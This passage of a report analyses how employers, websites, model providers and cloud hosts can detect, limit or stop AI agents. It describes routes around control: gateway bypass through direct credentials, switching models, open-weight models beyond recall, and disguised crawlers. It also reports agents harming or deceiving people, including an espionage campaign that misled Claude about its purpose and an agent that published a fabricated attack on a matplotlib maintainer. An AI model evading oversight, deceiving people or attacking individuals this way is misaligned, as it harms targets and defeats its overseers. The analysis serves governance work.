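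An employer could instead permit only approved destinations, which would stop an unknown relay, but developers would then need permission for every site they download software or documentation from. Blocking the hosts in eight catalog entries would interrupt other work too, because those hosts also carry traffic unrelated to AI models.

If an approved coding assistant and the analyst's own script use the same provider, they look the same in network logs and to a filter that checks only destinations, so the filter must allow both or block both. To distinguish them, it would need to decrypt the traffic and look for something like the account's key, or have the laptop report which program opened the connection.

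Encryption is also making it harder to see which sites a program contacts. Encrypted Client Hello, a recent internet standard, hides the site's name. Canale and Soulis note that the site may still be identifiable from its IP address or from the DNS lookup that preceded the connection.

Microsoft Defender can inspect the traffic between some agents and their models for hidden malicious instructions. According to jeffreyappel.nl, a security practitioner's blog, this works only for agents that are on Microsoft's list and don't use HTTP/3, a newer web protocol, or certificate pinning. A program with certificate pinning accepts only the certificates it expects, so it rejects a connection that inspection software has intercepted.

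The filter can't block the home agent's connection to its model, because the open-weight model runs on the same computer. The same is true of a laptop agent with a local model, even inside the office. The employer can still filter either agent's connection to the customer database.

A platform agent's traffic starts in the provider's cloud and does not have to cross the employer's network. Microsoft has extended its network controls to agents built in Copilot Studio, so customers can filter those agents' traffic inside the platform. Customers would need a comparable control in a rival cloud to filter agents running there.

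### Checking each tool call

Device rules and network filters decide only whether an agent may run or connect, whereas a gateway between an agent and its tools can permit some actions and refuse others. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a prototype that works this way.

Suppose the analyst's agent tries to export the customer list. AgenticRei intercepts the call before the tool runs and reduces it to a subject (the agent), an action (export) and a resource (the customer list). A policy engine then compares these with the company's rules. If a rule permits the export, the tool runs. The agent receives a refusal if a rule prohibits the export, if no rule applies, or if the policy engine has an error or times out.

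The language model has no part in this decision, so a malicious document that misleads the model cannot change the rules. The checks add little delay, each taking less than 10 milliseconds in preliminary measurements on one machine.

The policies can also settle conflicts between rules. A company might prohibit all exports of regulated data but let an agent export the data if it presents a credential from the compliance department. In AgenticRei, the policy specifies which issuer's credentials to accept and gives the exception priority over the prohibition. The prototype only simulates the credential check, by matching the issuer's name, and Joshi and colleagues were still connecting it to production systems.

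Some rules permit an action but impose a duty on the agent that takes it. For example, an agent may install software on a company computer but must then notify the head of security. AgenticRei records a deadline for the notification and raises an alert if the agent misses it. The software is already installed by then, so the duty helps people respond to the installation but doesn't prevent it.

A policy can be only as specific as the tool call. "Delete customer record" is easy to judge. But if the tool runs any command the agent writes, a rule for "run command" would cover both listing a folder and erasing it. To tell these apart, the gateway would have to interpret the command itself, and a command can start a script whose effects are hard to predict. Companies can avoid much of this by giving agents narrow tools.

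The gateway's checks work only if the agent cannot reach the tool by another route. The analyst's laptop agent might have an approved connection to the customer database through the gateway, but also a command shell and her database password. It could then connect to the database directly and skip every check. To prevent this, the employer has to make the database refuse connections that do not come from the gateway, and keep the gateway's credential away from employees and agents.

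Local tools are harder to cover. An agent can start an MCP server as another process on the same laptop and exchange messages with it through the operating system. Those messages never cross the network, so a gateway in the company's data centre cannot intercept them.

Microsoft Defender's runtime protection checks agents on the laptop itself. It uses hooks, which are points in an agent's loop where the agent lets outside software inspect and stop what it is doing. According to Microsoft, Defender checks the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each tool's response. If it detects a prompt injection in a tool's response, such as hidden text on a web page, it can block the resulting action.

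This protection works only if the agent's developer provides the hooks. Microsoft's documentation initially listed Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI as supported. *Agent 365 Enhanced With Granular Controls for AI Agents Running Locally* (Smith, 2026) reports that the list had grown to five by July, with Codex CLI, the GitHub Copilot apps and OpenClaw added. The device must also be enrolled in Defender, with Microsoft's antivirus software in active mode.

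Runtime protection also looks for malicious instructions, so it may not detect a problem if the analyst herself tells an unapproved agent to change 4,000 records. Her employer would need a separate policy on which agents may change records and how many they may change.

A platform can apply a gateway most thoroughly to the platform agent, because it runs that agent and can control its routes to tools. The home agent must also go through the gateway to use a database that accepts no other connections. Once it has its own copy of the records, however, it can read them without going through the gateway.

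### Whether blocking drives agents out of sight

An employer that closes these routes may lose sight of the agents it was trying to control. Otsuka and colleagues make this argument about zero-trust systems, which grant no access until a user or program has proved its identity. These systems refuse any agent without a company-issued credential, including some that do legitimate work for employees who have no practical way to get them credentials. Those employees then move their agents to channels the company does not log.

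Otsuka and colleagues consider this a structural problem, because any requirement strict enough to keep out untrustworthy agents will also keep out some harmless ones whose operators lack the resources to comply. The requirement then favours operators' resources over agents' trustworthiness. The analyst's team, which has no engineers, could not get a credential for a careful agent, even though an engineering department could get one for a careless agent. A lower standard would admit more dangerous agents, and Otsuka and colleagues say that helping people meet the higher one is an unsolved problem.

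Strict rules plausibly exclude some legitimate agents. The argument also requires that their operators keep running them elsewhere, but Otsuka and colleagues give no data on how many do. They cite a survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents but actively monitored or secured only 47.1% of them on average. This suggests overconfidence, but it does not show that blocking moved any agents out of sight.

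Even if some agents move, blocking may still reduce the total harm. Let *h* be the expected harm from an unapproved agent on a company laptop, *H* the expected harm from the same agent after it moves out of sight, and *d* the share of blocked agents that move. If the others stop, blocking increases the total harm only when

d × H > h

If 20 out of 100 blocked agents moved, each would have to become more than five times as harmful for the block to backfire. This calculation leaves out the value of the legitimate work that the block stops, which an employer would also have to consider.

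Moving an agent off a monitored device can make it more or less harmful. An agent on the analyst's home computer may lose access to the customer database, which limits the damage it can do there. But if she first copies the records to that computer, her employer can't log what the agent does with them or delete the copy. Displacement is easiest when her password still works from home, because the agent can then keep its access without running on the monitored laptop.

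### The evidence on bans

In the 2025 global study of 48,000 people, many employees admitted breaking their organisation's rules on AI and hiding their use, which somewhat supports the displacement argument. But the study did not compare similar employees with and without a ban, so it cannot show whether bans caused the concealment. Employees might instead hide their use because they fear colleagues will think less of their work.

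Breaking a policy is also different from getting around a technical block. An employee can ignore a rule against pasting company data into a chatbot without changing how she works. If her laptop blocks an agent, she has to find another program, another device or another route to the data. Some people would make that effort and others would give up, but the survey does not measure either group.

Canale and Soulis also cite a mathematical model of "bring your own AI", the practice of using personal AI tools at work, in which prohibition leaves risk close to the baseline. This suggests that bans achieve little, which is a weaker claim than Otsuka and colleagues make when they say that enforcement creates evasion. Because such a model calculates its results from chosen inputs, the finding depends on whether those inputs match how employees behave.

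Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that staff had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Individual cases like this one show why a company might want a ban, but not whether a ban shifts employees' use elsewhere. Testing that would require measuring what employees used before and after the ban, including on their own devices.

Canale and Soulis share the concern about displacement, arguing that blocking without visibility only pushes use into less visible channels. Agent Detector therefore shows users a notice they must acknowledge instead of blocking the agent. But their experiments tested detection and did not compare the notice with a block. The notice might persuade an employee who did not know the rule, but it would do little to stop one who knew it and had decided the agent was worth the risk.

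### Approved alternatives

The usual reply to the displacement argument is that employers should offer an approved tool that does the same job. The analyst wants her records updated, and she has less reason to run an agent at home if she can get a platform agent quickly. This fits the NCSC's explanation that people turn to shadow IT when approved tools lack a function or take too long to obtain.

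Canale and Soulis include approved alternatives in a simple model of how unapproved tools accumulate. The model counts the scripts, automations and other items that agents create. Let *A* be the number of employees who use unapproved agents, and *ρ* the number of items each of them creates per month. The organisation retires a share *δ* of all items each month. A fraction *φ* of the items are themselves agentic, and each of those creates *σ* more items per month. The total in the next month is then

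Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

If the organisation retires items faster than agentic items create new ones (δ > σφ), the total settles at ρA/(δ − σφ). With Canale and Soulis's illustrative values of ρ = 0.5, δ = 0.15 and σφ = 0.10, it settles at 10 items per employee if every employee uses an unapproved agent, and at five if approved alternatives halve the number of users.

If the organisation retires only 5% of items a month, the total instead grows by at least 5% a month, however few people use unapproved agents. Halving the number of users from the start would halve the total at any given time, but the total would still reach the same levels about 14 months later. In this case alternatives only delay the build-up, and the organisation still has to find and retire what the agents have made.

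The values are not measurements, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ. The model may also overstate the benefit of approved alternatives, because an approved agent can write unapproved scripts too. An employer that replaced the analyst's laptop agent with a platform agent would still need rules about what the new agent could create.

Survey evidence suggests approved tools do not fully replace unapproved ones. In the 2025 study, 58% of employees regularly used AI at work. Canale and Soulis report that 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools provided by their employer. If both percentages refer to the same group, at least 12% used both. Some of these people may have had good reasons, such as needing to do a task that their employer's tool could not do. The figures do not show how many would have used public tools if their employer had provided nothing.

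An employer could test this by giving an approved agent to some teams a few months before others and comparing the number of unapproved agents in each group. It would need to look beyond company laptops, because a fall there could mean either that people had switched to the approved agent or that they had moved their own agents to home computers.

When a data-protection rule stops an employee from sending a prompt to an AI application in Microsoft's Edge browser, the browser can offer to open Microsoft 365 Copilot, an approved alternative where she can send the same prompt. This feature became generally available in May (Microsoft, 2026). It reduces the interruption that might lead someone to try another device, but it applies only to prompts in a browser, not to the actions of an agent on a laptop. Microsoft, which has argued that app blocking and firewall rules "don't necessarily translate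 to AI use", has a commercial interest in directing employees to Copilot because it sells the product.

An approved alternative also needs an approval process that people can complete. Otsuka and colleagues suggest research into tiered verification, with strong credentials required only where the risk is high. The analyst might fill in a short form to register an agent that reads postcodes, but need a security review before the agent could delete records. Strictness and access would still conflict, but for fewer agents.

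The employer could also keep an agent it had intended to block. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 unapproved systems. After finding them, the organisations phased some out, replaced others and kept the rest, to be managed by the IT department or a business unit. If the analyst's laptop agent does useful work, her employer could rebuild it on the company's platform with its own credentials and narrower permissions, which would leave her little reason to take it home.

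## Stopping agents through websites, model providers and hosts

If the analyst takes her agent home, her employer can no longer block it. Other parties may still be able to refuse it something it needs, whether or not she agrees. A website can reject its requests, a model provider can close the account it uses, and a cloud company can switch off a server it runs on.

Chan and colleagues proposed in January 2024 that services and cloud companies could act as enforcers in this way, for instance by refusing agents without identifiers. They had in mind agents that people download and run themselves, where no deployer can label the agent's requests or log its actions.

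The argument assumes that most operators will choose whichever option is easier. An agent can use an interface built for software more easily than a web page designed for people, so many operators would accept an identifier in order to use that interface. Operators who want to hide can still use the web page.

### The authors' own objections

Chan and colleagues raise serious objections to their own proposal. A handful of companies supply most cloud computing, so if those companies inspected what their customers ran, they would be monitoring much of society. The companies could infer sensitive facts about customers, and attackers could steal the inspection results from any company with poor security.

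Enforcement by services could also concentrate power. If useful services accepted only agents from certified deployers, people would have to use those deployers' agents, even if the deployers kept excessive logs or their agents worked badly in the user's language. If only a few deployers were certified, a fault at one of them could affect a large part of the economy.

Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and requiring identifiers only for high-risk services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens. They also suggest free certification, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues the certificates websites use for encrypted connections.

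Free certification would keep small operators from being shut out, but services would learn less about each agent. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web domain, not that the applicant is honest, and a fraudster could get an agent identifier on the same terms. Stricter checks might exclude the fraudster but might also exclude the analyst, the same problem Otsuka and colleagues found with company credentials.

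### How a signed web request works

Websites have long recognised automated visitors by the name a program gives in its requests or by its network address. Both are unreliable, because any program can copy another's name and cloud companies rent addresses out to many customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft standard that is part of an effort called Web Bot Auth, proposes using a digital signature instead. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic, and Major works at Google.

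Suppose a travel company runs an agent that books hotels. The company creates a private key for the agent and publishes the matching public key in a file at a fixed location on its own website. When the agent requests a page from a hotel's site, it adds three headers, which are lines of information sent with the request:

- Signature-Agent contains the address of the travel company's website.
- Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, when the signature was created, when it expires and which key to check it with.
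- Signature contains the signature itself.

The hotel's server fetches the key file, unless it already has a recent copy, and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, someone with a key published at that address signed the request. The hotel can then allow, slow down or block requests linked to that address. The two companies need no prior arrangement, and the travel company can change its keys without building a new reputation.

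The signature covers at least the name of the hotel's site and the Signature-Agent entry. If it covers only these, anyone who copied it could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. The travel company can reduce this risk by also signing the page's address and the type of request. Protecting the content of a booking form takes a further step, which the draft leaves optional.

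The draft has no way to revoke a key immediately. If a thief steals the agent's key, the travel company can remove the public key from its file, but hotels will accept the stolen key until their copies of the file expire. In the draft's example, a copy lasts for a day, so a hotel that fetched the file just before the travel company removed the key could accept the thief's requests for almost a day.

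A valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. To check authorisation, a service would need something like the delegation tokens described earlier. An operator whose address is blocked can also set up a new one. Meunier and Major write that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised".

The IETF's authentication standard for web bots is behind schedule. Its *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page shows that the working group originally planned to submit the standard for approval by the end of April 2026. The IETF's record of Meunier and Major's draft shows that the group adopted it only on 1 September. Some operators already send signatures based on earlier versions.

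Signing also makes an agent's activity easier to track across sites. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let a site separate wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit its rate, without linking a request to a particular sender. This would address part of the privacy objection, but the proposal is also only a draft.

### Requests without a signature

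A hotel that rejected every unsigned request would turn away its human customers, because people's browsers do not normally sign requests. Meunier and Major warn that a website cannot tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a person, an agent that has never adopted the standard, or an agent trying to hide. To refuse only unsigned agents, the hotel needs another way to distinguish them from people.

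This is unnecessary on an interface that only software uses, where the hotel can require a signature on every request. On pages meant for people, the hotel might use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to be easy for people and hard for software. Chan and colleagues suggest that new tests might detect disguised agents, but say the tests would have to keep working as agents improve. A test can also block people by mistake. If a site had 9,800 human visitors and 200 undeclared agents a day, a test that stopped 90% of the agents and wrongly rejected 2% of the people would block 180 agents and 196 people.

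A service could ask for proof of identity for risky actions, as a bank does when somebody opens an account. Chan and colleagues note that an agent might use forged or stolen documents. Even a genuine document shows only that a real person holds the account, so the analyst could pass the check herself and then let her agent use the browser.

Some limits work without distinguishing agents from people. If the employer's database allowed each login to change 50 records an hour, an agent working from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. could alter 400 records instead of 4,000. A bank can hold a large payment until the customer confirms it, whether she or her agent requested it. These limits also slow legitimate work, so they suit actions that people rarely need to do quickly.

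*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) argues that sites should give an agent acting for a person the same access as that person, with limits on how often it can send requests and a standard way for it to identify itself. This would preserve the user's choice of tools. But a site that did this would still need another way to limit agents that open many accounts or don't identify themselves.

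Bandara and colleagues also describe the economic reasons for blocking. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which they say carries more than 16% of global internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers (programs that collect pages in bulk) unless a site permitted them. By mid-2025, Anthropic's crawler was collecting 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back to a website. That ratio helps explain why publishers want to block or charge crawlers, but it is weak evidence about an agent that opens a few pages to complete a purchase for one person.

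### Cloudflare and Perplexity

Cloudflare and Perplexity, an AI search company, disagreed publicly about whether some of Perplexity's traffic came from crawlers or from agents acting for users. In August 2025 Cloudflare published *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Its staff had set up new websites that no search engine had indexed and used robots.txt files to ask automated visitors to stay away. When they asked Perplexity's service about the sites, it gave detailed answers about their content.

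Cloudflare reported that sites that blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers then received requests that imitated an ordinary Chrome browser and came from addresses Perplexity had not published. It estimated that there were three to six million of these requests a day. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the undeclared traffic.

Perplexity replied in *Agents or Bots? Making Sense of AI on the Open Web* that it fetched pages because users had asked questions about them and did not store the content to train models. It also accused Cloudflare of attributing to it millions of requests from BrowserBase, an outside browser service it used only occasionally.

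The test with new websites is good evidence that Perplexity's service obtained pages whose owners had asked automated visitors to stay away, but it does not show how many of the millions of daily requests were Perplexity's. Perplexity's point about users is a reason to treat its requests differently from bulk crawling. It does not justify making those requests look like they come from Chrome, because an agent can act for a person and still identify itself.

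Cloudflare sits between visitors and a large number of websites, so it was able to apply the new rules for many customers at once. This makes it an effective enforcement point and an example of the concentrated power that worried Chan and colleagues. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest, since it sells both protection from bots and a system that lets sites charge crawlers for access.

### Amazon and Perplexity

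Amazon's dispute with Perplexity was about an agent that runs on the customer's own computer. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. In late 2025, Amazon sent Perplexity a letter telling it to stop, and Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

Amazon then sued, alleging that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome and that, when Amazon put up a technical barrier, Perplexity released an update within a day that got past it. If so, Amazon sought a court order because its own technical enforcement had failed.

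In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, that kept the Assistant out of Amazon shoppers' accounts. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the order later that month and overturned it on 4 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously ruled on how the main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to AI agents.

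To win under that law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the Assistant takes screenshots of the pages in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's browser then makes the requests to Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

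Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. It argued that Comet's Assistant did far more than display pages, and pointed out that Perplexity had compared it to an efficient human shopper. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari filling in a customer's address and payment details. Perplexity also argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

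Without choosing between these comparisons, the Ninth Circuit held that the Assistant is a tool, that the law applies to people and companies, and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court also found that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

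The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's statement that it was not creating a new legal regime for agents or deciding whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on the article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, points out that this means Amazon might bring claims against customers instead. Goldman also expects courts to look closely at how much an agent's developer does for its users, since a more active developer might count as the party accessing the site.

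The Ninth Circuit's most recent ruling, on 10 September, left the August decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon was now relying on contract law instead of hacking law.

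Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's assistant. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon said that Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse, that Muse did not identify itself, and that it appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that it could use stored details without seeing passwords or payment methods.

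The Muse block shows that a site can refuse an agent without a court order, and can sometimes recognise one that doesn't identify itself. Constantin does not explain how Amazon recognised the agent. A widely used product is probably easier to recognise than a script one person wrote, because the site has many more visits to study.

Amazon also had a company to sue. Comet's Assistant depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity could have obeyed a court order to stop the Assistant from shopping on Amazon. No company sends instructions to the analyst's home agent, so if it used Amazon, Amazon could act only against her or her account.

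### Closing an account with a model provider

A model provider can stop an agent more directly than a website can, because the agent needs the model to choose every action. If the provider closes the analyst's account, the next request from the agent on her laptop fails and its loop stops, wherever the laptop is. Closing the account does not undo changes the agent has already made or stop scripts it has scheduled that run without a model.

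The provider first has to notice a problem. Chan and colleagues note that some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps logs only briefly or not at all. Providers may still check requests as they arrive, but a check on a single request can miss a plan spread over hundreds. An operator can also build one agent from several companies' models, so each company sees only part of the work. If the agent reaches the model through an aggregator, the provider may know only the aggregator's account and need the aggregator's help to cut off one person.

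In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own and told the model it was helping a security company with legitimate tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions.

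Anthropic investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. The attackers had already broken into a small number of their targets. Anthropic could connect activity against many targets, while each target could see at most the attack on its own systems. A provider can therefore find campaigns that individual victims would miss.

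Closing the accounts ended the group's use of Claude through them, but they could still open new accounts or try another model. The case also can't show how much misuse providers miss, because a provider can report only what it detects.

### Switching models

Canale and Soulis found that many agents let the user change the model with a single setting. If a model provider closes an operator's account, the agent therefore stops only until the operator chooses another provider. Stopping it permanently would require every provider the operator could use to refuse service.

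Suppose an operator can turn to *n* providers, and each independently has a probability *p* of detecting and refusing the agent. The chance that all of them refuse is

P(stopped) = pⁿ

If five providers each independently have a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Providers could raise that chance by telling each other which accounts they had closed, but this would spread information about customers, and one company's mistake could cut off an innocent person everywhere.

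An open-weight model on the operator's own computer acts as a provider that never refuses. Its probability of refusal, *p*, is zero, so the product is zero, however careful the commercial providers are. The developer can remove the model from its website or restrict later versions, but cannot recall or disable copies that people have already downloaded.

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can restore some control because they can close accounts just as other model providers can. But a customer who loses her account may be able to move the same model to another host or to her own computer.

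Switching may still leave the operator with a weaker model. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that the most capable models were available only through deployers, and a model small enough for a home computer will generally be weaker than the best commercial ones. That difference could matter a great deal to a group breaking into well-defended networks, but it would matter much less to the analyst, whose agent only has to update customer records. Account closure therefore works best against agents that need a model their operators cannot run themselves.

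### What a cloud company learns about its customers

Chan and colleagues' proposal for cloud companies concerns large deployments of agents. Businesses usually rent computing power because it is cheaper than buying their own, and large deployments use enough of it for cloud companies to notice.

A cloud company that verified its customers' identities, as banks do in "know your customer" checks, would know who was responsible for each account. Its billing records would show how many machines each customer rented and for how long, but not whether those machines were running agents, forecasting the weather or rendering a film. To find out, the company would have to question the customer or inspect the work, which raises the privacy objection again.

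The amount of computing is also a poor guide to the number of agents. When an agent uses a commercial model over the internet, nearly all the computation happens on the provider's machines. The program running the loop spends much of its time waiting for the model's answers, so one cheap server could run many agents. The model provider would see heavy use, but the company renting out the server might notice nothing unusual.

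An agent with a local model uses more computing, but still very little by the standards of AI regulation. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, that it processes. Suppose the analyst's home agent uses a model with 8 billion parameters and processes 2,000 tokens for each of 4,000 customer records. The total is

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 2,000 × 4,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations

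A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. The analyst's job is nearly 800 million times smaller. The threshold was meant for training powerful models, not running them, but even a threshold a million times lower would not have covered her agent. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover an enormous amount of ordinary computing.

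An operator with many agents could stay below a threshold by splitting them among several cloud companies. The companies could detect this only by comparing customer records, which would show them even more of what people do.

Scale matters less once somebody has complained. If a hotel found that an agent on a rented server was making fraudulent bookings, it could give the cloud company the server's network address and the times of the requests. The company could then look up the customer and shut down the server, however small it was. This would also stop any other software on that server, and the operator could restart the agent elsewhere from a copy. But investigators would still have a name from the customer check, unless the customer had used false documents.

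None of this applies to the home agent, because it runs on the analyst's own computer, which the seller cannot switch off.

### Who can stop the home agent

The table shows what each outside party could do if the analyst refused to switch off her home agent, which logs in to her employer's database with her password.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Employer, as owner of the customer database | Requests and changes under the analyst's login | Access to the database, but not work on records already copied |
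| Another website | The agent's requests to that site, which may look like hers | Use of that site, if it recognises the agent or closes her account |
| Payment service | Payments from her account | Those payments, by refusing them or waiting for her to confirm |
| Developer of the open-weight model | At most, that somebody downloaded the model | Nothing on her computer |
| Commercial model provider | Nothing, unless she switches to its model | Only requests to its own model |
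| Cloud company | Nothing, unless she moves the agent to a rented server | Only a server that she rents from it |

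## What visibility achieves without control

Suppose a colleague tells the analyst's employer about the agent she runs at home. The employer still cannot switch the agent off, but the company can check which records her login has changed, correct them, warn the customers affected, or ask her to stop. Knowing about an agent can therefore help people limit harm even when they cannot stop the agent. How much harm they prevent depends on what they can do with the information.

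### Five uses of information about agents

A security team that has found 300 agents cannot examine them all in a week, so it needs to rank them by how much damage they could do. Teams that fix software vulnerabilities have the same problem on a larger scale. Tens of thousands of new vulnerabilities appear every year, but attackers use fewer than 4% of all known ones, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Since November 2021, CISA has published a catalog of vulnerabilities that there is evidence attackers have used. In June 2026, it ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and put off lower-risk ones (CISA, 2026).

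A ranking reduces risk only if somebody can fix the items at the top. Experts cited in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), a study for the security company Bitsight, say repairs are slow partly because cybersecurity teams often find vulnerabilities but depend on a separate IT team to fix them. A team that finds agents may likewise depend on the managers of the departments that use them.

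Information can also be used to warn people who might be harmed. A bank that learns an agent is using stolen passwords can reset them. A warning is less useful to people who can't protect themselves. CISA's catalog includes only vulnerabilities that have a remedy, and Edwards points out that a warning with a deadline would be of little use if nothing could be done.

After an incident, information may help trace the harm to a person. Tracing usually requires a company that can link the agent's account to a name, and often a court or regulator that can make the company disclose the name. The analyst's home agent is easy to trace because it uses her login.

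Some operators may behave more carefully if they expect to be traced. The effect depends on the penalty as well as the chance of being identified. With a fine of $10,000, raising that chance from 1% to 20% raises the expected penalty from $100 to $2,000. With no fine or other consequence, the expected penalty stays at zero. An employer has some power to deter its employees even where it has no technical control, because they have jobs to lose, but it has no such power over strangers on the internet.

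Finally, records of what agents do can inform later rules. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, decides whom to hire and then assesses their work. A bias in its decisions might be hard to notice at one company and become clear only in records from many. Testing the agent before release might not reveal the bias, because users connect agents to new tools and instruct them in different ways. A regulator would still need the authority to write better rules, and those rules would come too late for applicants the agent had already rejected.

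### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires a person who understands the code to take part in every contribution. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how the agent then researched him online and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The post, about 1,100 words long, presented invented details as fact.

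The agent's activity on GitHub was public, and a reader showed Shambaugh how to extract it. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals for 59 hours and had published the post eight hours into that period. This was good evidence that software was doing the work.

Some of this visibility helped. Shambaugh had recognised the author as an agent before the post appeared, so he did not mistake it for the work of an obsessive person who might be physically dangerous. He began writing a public reply the same day, to give anyone who searched for his name another account of the dispute. He believes this has protected his reputation so far. He had experience with agents and several free hours, which many other targets would lack.

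The public record did not identify the operator. The agent ran on OpenClaw, which people can install without registering. It had also used Moltbook, a social network for agents that required only an unverified account on X. Shambaugh concluded that it was impossible in practice to find out whose computer was running such an agent.

The operator eventually came forward, but anonymously. According to Shambaugh, the operator described the agent as a social experiment and said it ran in a virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post.

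Even the detailed timeline did not show who had decided on the attack. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the post, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. The operator denied ordering the attack and published a file, supposedly the agent's personality file, which included the instruction "Don't stand down". Outsiders could not check this account against the agent's full logs, because only its activity on GitHub was public. If a court had to decide whether the operator intended the harm, the missing messages between the operator and the agent would matter more than the 59 hours of visible activity.

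In his original post, Shambaugh wrote that there was "no central actor in control of these agents that can shut them down". This is true of the running program, which only its operator could reliably stop. A model provider could have closed the operator's account, but the operator was already using several providers. GitHub was in a stronger position because the agent submitted its code, comments and blog posts there. Closing the agent's GitHub account would have blocked that route, but the agent could still have published elsewhere.

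Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account, because he wanted to preserve the public record. He also asked the operator to shut the agent down. The day before he published the operator's explanation, the agent was no longer active on GitHub. It is unclear whether his request, the publicity or something else persuaded the operator.

Wikipedia's editors had more control over a different agent, which had written articles for the encyclopedia, and they banned it from contributing. According to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, the agent then wrote several blog posts complaining about the ban. The editors could not prevent this because their control did not extend to other sites.

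The matplotlib case may still influence later rules. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, has a copy of one of Shambaugh's posts. Shambaugh has called for rules that would make operators traceable and liable and require platforms to enforce them.

### What happened to 27 shadow systems

Someone who discovers a system inside a company may know exactly who runs it and still be unable to change it. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 shadow systems that examined what organisations did after such discoveries. Its researchers conducted 35 interviews in 2015 and 2016 with managers, developers, users and consultants. The systems belonged to organisations based in Germany or Switzerland, and all predated today's agents.

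| What the organisation did | Systems |
|---|---|
| Phased the system out without a replacement | 4 |
| Replaced it with another system | 11 |
| Kept it and transferred it to the IT department | 4 |
| Kept it under the business unit that created it | 8 |

The organisations stopped using 15 of the systems and kept 12. The ones they dropped generally had both technical problems and problems with the people or suppliers involved. For example, a recycling firm dropped its truck-routing system, which ran on an outdated platform, after the company developing the software went bankrupt.

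The marketing department at a bank had its own customer database. The IT department discovered it and wanted more control, but marketing blocked the transfer and kept developing the database with an outside consultant. The bank added the database to its official list of applications. The IT department had gained visibility but not control, even though both departments worked for the same company.

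Systems that many people used were harder to remove. Of the eight in wide use, organisations discontinued only two. This is a reason to look for agents early, before several departments have built their work around them.

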